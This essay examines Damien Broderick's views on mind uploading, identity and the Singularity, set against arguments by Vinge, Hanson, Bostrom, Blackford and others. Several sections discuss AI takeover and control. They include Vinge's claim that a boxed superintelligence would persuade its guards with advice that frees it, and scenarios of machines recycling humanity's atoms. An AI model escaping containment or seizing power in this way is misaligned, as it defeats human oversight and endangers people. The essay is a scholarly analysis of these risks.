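Broderick's main worry about uploading was whether he would survive it, and he argued about this on the Extropian mailing list before the first edition came out. In *Re: Uploading, info theory, and threads of consciousness*, Broderick (1996) wrote that if the original person survives the scan, the copy is obviously someone else. He would not accept a lethal injection in exchange for even a hundred perfect copies of himself. He also rejected the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that an exact emulation of you would be you, even if someone built it 100 billion years from now.

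A few days later a correspondent asked whether anyone could tell a person who had uploaded quickly from one who had uploaded slowly. Broderick (1996), in *Re: Uploading*, agreed that nobody could, but said this was only a test from the outside. He wanted to know whether people would be willing to die so that an exact copy of them could exist elsewhere. He didn't deny that a computer could be conscious. In his view, we believe we will wake up tomorrow as the same person because our bodies and the general activity of our brains continue through the night.

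Broderick used fiction to work through the problem, especially stories by the Australian writer Greg Egan. In Egan's "Learning to Be Me", which SF Encyclopedia dates to 1990, people carry a jewel in their heads that learns to imitate the brain. A "teacher" adjusts the jewel whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's, so that it can eventually take over from the brain. The narrator realizes that the jewel must be wondering, too, whether it is the real person or the copy (Egan 1995).

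Broderick also mentioned James Kelly's story "Think Like a Dinosaur", in which aliens can transmit people across space but insist on killing the original who stays behind. He said he would go "kicking and screaming" unless he stayed in perfect, continuous connection with his double. In that case, he thought he would soon get used to it, as if he had dozed off on a plane and woken up in another town.

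Broderick (2001), in *Re: uploads, identity, etc*, gave a different reason for the same attitude. He would save cake for his future self because that self would remember making the choice, but he would never remember what happened to an identical copy sitting beside him. This is a good reason not to identify with a duplicate living alongside you, but it doesn't rule out destructive uploading, because the upload would remember your whole life up to the scan, including your decision to go ahead. To refuse destructive uploading, Broderick still needed his earlier view that the body has to continue too.

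Chalmers gives two opposing arguments about whether a person would survive uploading. In the first, a scan leaves the original unharmed, so the upload seems to be only a copy, and it is odd to think that destroying the original would turn the copy into that person. In the second, surgeons replace one percent of a brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. No single operation seems to kill anyone, yet after 100 months the whole brain is artificial. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive this gradual method, which resembles Broderick's exception for an unbroken connection. He leans towards thinking they would also survive instant destructive uploading, but would hesitate to try it.

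Philosophers disagree about a closely related case, a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent the view that the person dies.

One reviewer of the 1997 edition agreed that Egan's stories were troubling, but expected the worry to fade once uploading became routine. Chalmers makes a similar prediction about the gradual method, since few people would believe that friends who seemed unchanged had died. They are probably right about what people would come to believe, but an upload would report that it had survived whether or not the original person had, so no number of such reports could show that people survive uploading. Broderick recognised this difficulty. He admitted that an expert could trick him into believing in the connection with his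 double, and wrote that he would "rather not be deceived in that way".

### Can anyone describe a superhuman mind?

A new upload is the easiest case to describe because it still has human motives, so Hanson can apply ordinary economics to it. That approach becomes less useful the more the upload edits itself or merges with others.

Yudkowsky thought Broderick should not have tried to go further. In his 1997 review, he divided the book's subjects into the near future and things that "aren't really our concern". Broderick had called for careful thought about what being uploaded would be like, but Yudkowsky said nobody could come to understand the singularity that way. He said writers' guesses would be wrong however strange they made them.

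Broderick and other writers on the singularity used the word "Power" for a superintelligence whose motives humans cannot follow. Clemmensen objected that nobody could predict what a Power would do without knowing its motives. Yet he himself suggested that a superintelligence that wanted as much computing power as possible might turn the Sun into a neutron star, because signals would have a shorter distance to travel in such dense matter. So a guess about motives, combined with known physics, leads to a prediction, even if the guess is very uncertain. By 1998 Clemmensen was saying that no one could assign a probability to any action that physics allows. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) replied that this seemed "clearly false" if taken literally.

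Sandberg worried that such claims end inquiry, much as appeals to the will of God do. Hanson agreed and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded people for trying. Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish apparently can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so should be able to understand a more powerful mind at least in general terms.

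Broderick never really chose between these positions. He wrote the book even though, in the 2001 edition, he called his project "both quixotic and impossible" and likened it to a theologian's attempt to understand the mind of God.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and fell back on a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than past progress. He argued that a superhuman self could be fairly familiar because most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious. A superhuman might have a far larger unconscious that sorts vast amounts of information, while the part that makes the final decisions is not much deeper than a person. People might then understand what such a mind had decided but not how it reached the decision.

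## Did he think humans would keep control?

Broderick never said firmly whether people would be able to overrule a superhuman mind, and they might not be, even if they understood its decisions. He wanted the public to debate the Spike early enough to influence it, but he also thought that the minds that existed after it might do whatever they liked with us. Vinge had already worked through the problem of control in 1993 and reached bleaker conclusions.

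### Why Vinge thought control would fail

Good had predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had skipped the most disturbing part. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

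Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent such machines. Every advance in automation gives somebody an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against the research would just mean that someone else got there first. He expected the work to go on even if all the world's governments were "in deadly fear of it". This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but it is weaker against a ban that all the main competitors join and can check, which Vinge didn't consider.

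The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and that it threatened humanity's position. But he thought people could use it safely if they confined it physically or built rules into it. Vinge rejected both safeguards.

His objection to physical confinement is based on speed. If a machine thinks a million times faster than its guards, each of their days gives it about 2,700 years to think. The guards presumably want its advice, or they wouldn't have built it. Vinge had "little doubt" that it would eventually find advice that seemed helpful and also set it free. The guards could refuse to act on anything it told them, but then they would get no benefit from it.

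I think Vinge was overconfident about a machine that is only faster than us. His own example of a speeded-up dog shows that extra speed doesn't give a mind deeper insight. A fast human-level prisoner would be far better prepared than its guards but not necessarily shrewder, and it could learn about them only through whatever channel they allowed. His conclusion is more convincing for a mind that also thinks more deeply than we do, because the guards couldn't reliably check its advice.

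Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the more dangerous model. He still found the idea of an obedient machine "wonderful". He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times our abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free.

If prevention and confinement both failed, Vinge thought the results could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He asked readers to think about the different ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilization might still use minds of roughly human ability as parts of larger systems, and some of these might be so single-minded that we would consider them insane.

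Yet Vinge thought people had some influence, because they would start the process. He compared the process to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that perhaps nobody would know which push was the right one. In his 1998 replies, he was clear that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one. He worried most about a sudden transition during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take very big risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

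Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves. But he concluded that it could create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Broderick contributed to the same 1998 discussion, but he took up only the idea that people could influence how the change begins. He left out competition, confinement and built-in rules, the parts of Vinge's essay that made the change look hard to steer. This made steering it seem easier than Vinge had thought. Broderick did discuss extinction in 2000, and by 2014 he was also asking whether people could make AIs obey.

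### Hope and alarm

In 1998 Broderick suggested that the Spike might make some of humanity's oldest conflicts pointless. People would have no reason to steal goods if they could make their own in a "matter-compiler", and no reason to fear disease if they could rewrite their DNA with help from "wonderful augmented minds". He then asked whether this was just a cargo-cult delusion, a hope that a god in the machine would come to the rescue.

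He was more certain about the value of a much longer life. He thought people who told him life would lose its sweetness without death were consoling themselves, as prisoners do when they see no chance of escape. He accepted that some people would waste the extra time and that others would find it unbearable and kill themselves, but he expected most to go on learning. In a 1999 radio interview, which the broadcaster Ramona Koval reprinted in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*, he described the worst case as people staying the same forever, with a thousand years of bingo and TV dinners.

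His novel *The White Abacus*, published in the same year as the first edition of *The Spike*, offers a friendly picture of life with AIs. Its robot narrator wakes up "dizzy with love", and a conclave of AIs sends it to sit on a human committee. Broderick told Koval that most people in this universe live in "a kind of anarchistic collective of humans and ai". Humans there share power with the machines rather than command them. The novel is not a forecast, but it shows that he could imagine a good future without human control.

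By 2000, in "Tearing Toward the Spike", he was also describing much worse futures. Powers might have motives that nobody could guess, and might recycle our atoms for some project of their own. Long before that, malicious people might get hold of nanotechnology. Governments have experience with people who misuse weapons, and can try to catch or deter them. But a Power could want our atoms without being hostile, and threats would not deter it if it was strong enough to ignore them.

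The paper ends with a wide range of possible outcomes. We might live forever, or all die horribly. Our minds might move into computers and multiply very rapidly. The machines might transcend and "take us with them", or leave us behind in some peaceful backwater. Something much stranger might also happen. Broderick gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether he thought extinction was a remote possibility or about as likely as immortality.

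The omission matters most in his answer to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 *Wired* article, Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. He also warned that small groups might be able to use these technologies without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, but Broderick replied that the risks were worth taking.

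Whether a delay would be worth it depends on how large the risks are and how much the delay would reduce them. In 2000 a little under one percent of the world's people died each year. If the Spike would bring very long lives at once, then during a ten-year delay about eight percent of the people alive at the start would die before they could benefit. If we count only the people alive at the start, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than roughly eight percentage points. If we also count future generations, a much smaller reduction would justify it. Joy and Broderick could have agreed on this and still disagreed about research if their estimates of the danger were very different.

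### Hands on the reins

Broderick wanted people to start preparing for the danger early. In 1998 he called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence. He warned that if people put off the analysis because the subject seemed too frightening or too silly, they would lose the chance to keep "our hands on the reins". He immediately made fun of himself for the horse metaphor. In the interview with Koval, he said of cloning and other "wonderful and scary" technologies that people could shape their development, partly by choosing what to fund.

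By 2000 his proposals included a "think-ahead" programme and possibly moratoriums on some research. A moratorium would give people time to think, but Vinge's argument about competition applies to it. If only the more careful laboratories or countries observed it, the less careful ones would catch up or take the lead. To work, it would need rules for checking that everyone had stopped. It would also need a condition for ending it, or the same debate would start again when it expired.

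The Australian critic and philosopher Russell Blackford suggested that society might decline to build superhuman machines. This is a fair challenge to forecasts that extrapolate from trends. Moore's law predicts how much computing power people will be able to buy, but not whether they will choose to build a mind that could replace them. Broderick conceded part of the point when he considered moratoriums, since these would be decisions not to build.

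The two men later edited a collection of essays, *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), and each wrote an introduction. In his, Broderick still thought it likely that genuinely intelligent machines would arrive within 25 to 100 years. He also argued that public disapproval might not stop uploading, because people who believed they would survive the procedure would buy it as soon as it was available. This argument works for a service that a few willing customers can keep going, but less well for a project that needs enormous computers, which governments can find and shut down.

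The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested in 1998 that ordinary people might keep another kind of control. He argued that even if a small group moved far beyond everyone else, it would still depend on the rest of humanity for its physical needs and would have to protect itself from their envy. Vinge replied that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. That seems likely in the long run, but Benford's point could matter early on, when a superhuman mind would still need people to run power stations and build chips. People would have to use that control early, because it would be temporary.

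### Steering without a view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, thought the usual talk about unpredictability was mistaken. If people could know nothing about life after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help.

Bostrom argued that the most important fact about a superintelligence would be its values, which its creators could influence. Its technology would be so advanced that it could make the world match whatever it valued. Anyone who knew its values could therefore predict roughly where things were heading without knowing the details, just as someone playing a chess champion can predict who will win without knowing which moves the champion will make.

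Bostrom also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rebel and choose a worthier goal. Even if humans tend to do this, a superintelligence need not have human psychology. Its only goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Bostrom found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine on purpose, but he accepted that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values its makers never intended. Since it wouldn't change its fundamental values, it presumably wouldn't correct the mistake.

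This suggests a way round Vinge's objection to built-in rules. Vinge assumed that making a machine safe meant restraining it, which would put it at a disadvantage. A machine that already had its makers' values would need less restraint, so it might not lose much ability. But its makers would still have to give it the right values, and a competitor who skipped that work could finish sooner. Competition would therefore still make a serious mistake more likely.

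Bostrom's prediction is also simplest if one superintelligence becomes dominant. If several competed, no single set of values would decide the outcome. He thought economics would still make some of their behavior predictable, but the result might be a world that none of the designers had chosen.

If Bostrom was right, a Power's motives are the one thing its builders might know, even when its plans are far beyond them. Someone who thinks the motives will be unguessable whatever the design has no reason to prefer one design to another, but even believing that one has a 51 percent chance of going well and another a 50 percent chance is a reason to choose the first.

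If Powers were completely opaque, the case for a moratorium would be weaker too. People could still decide never to build one. But a temporary halt makes sense mainly if they can learn something useful in the meantime, and if they can learn how to make a Power safer, Powers are not completely opaque.

Broderick thought that after the middle of the century the lessons of history might be worthless, except perhaps for "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". But he also quoted Sandberg's warning that people who see the singularity as an all-powerful destiny come to feel helpless. His horizon recedes as people approach it, so they could keep making decisions about the part of the future they can see. That justifies preparing for the approach to the Spike, including job losses and dangerous uses of nanotechnology. But it gives little guidance on how to make the first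 Power friendly, where a mistake could be permanent.

### Successors or rivals

Some readers thought Broderick did not expect humans to keep control. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter grouped *The Spike* with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot* as books claiming that humanity was about to produce its own successors and make itself obsolete. He thought serious readers would have ignored such wild-sounding claims without the authors' respectable credentials and good reviews, but his examples of both concerned Kurzweil and Moravec, not Broderick.

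The description also fits Moravec better. According to Blackford in *Intelligence Unbound*, Moravec predicted in his 1988 book that human bodies would play a rapidly shrinking role, and that intelligent machines would either replace people or be what people had become. Broderick took both possibilities seriously without predicting either. Vinge thought the best possible outcome was for humans to become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly, perhaps even letting them seem to be in charge. On that view, humans would keep control only by becoming something else, and people who chose to remain as they are would lose it.

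In his 2014 introduction, "Machines of Loving Grace (Let's Hope)", Broderick was more worried about the machines themselves. He asked whether designers could "defang" dangerous AIs and make them obedient, and whether this would amount to slavery. He also asked whether people could at least encourage AIs to be benevolent if they became our intellectual superiors, and whether it was even technically possible to enforce friendship once they were beyond human comprehension. Vinge had raised similar questions in 1993, to which Broderick added the AIs' own interests. Broderick left the questions open.

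He offered one argument for expecting trouble. He wrote that competition between species is fiercest among close relatives because they need the same things. Our ancestors wiped out the other human-like species that came near their ecological niche, and the surviving chimpanzees and bonobos live "at our sufferance". He expected AIs and uploads to face the same pressures.

The argument is more convincing for uploads than for AIs. An upload could compete directly with people for jobs, and might want many of the same things. An AI with no use for food or farmland has less in common with us, so by Broderick's reasoning it should be less of a rival. Vinge similarly suggested in 1998 that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere quite different, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, but he added that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our territory. Humans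 have also driven many species to extinction without competing with them, simply by using their habitat for something else. An AI could do the same to us without resembling us at all, which is much closer to Broderick's earlier fear about our atoms.

The public debate that Broderick wanted has since begun and has included calls for a moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories did not stop. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is closer to the refusal that Blackford had in mind. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly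 supports it. But the statement is not binding, and if only one country acted on it, Vinge's objection that someone else would get there first would still apply.
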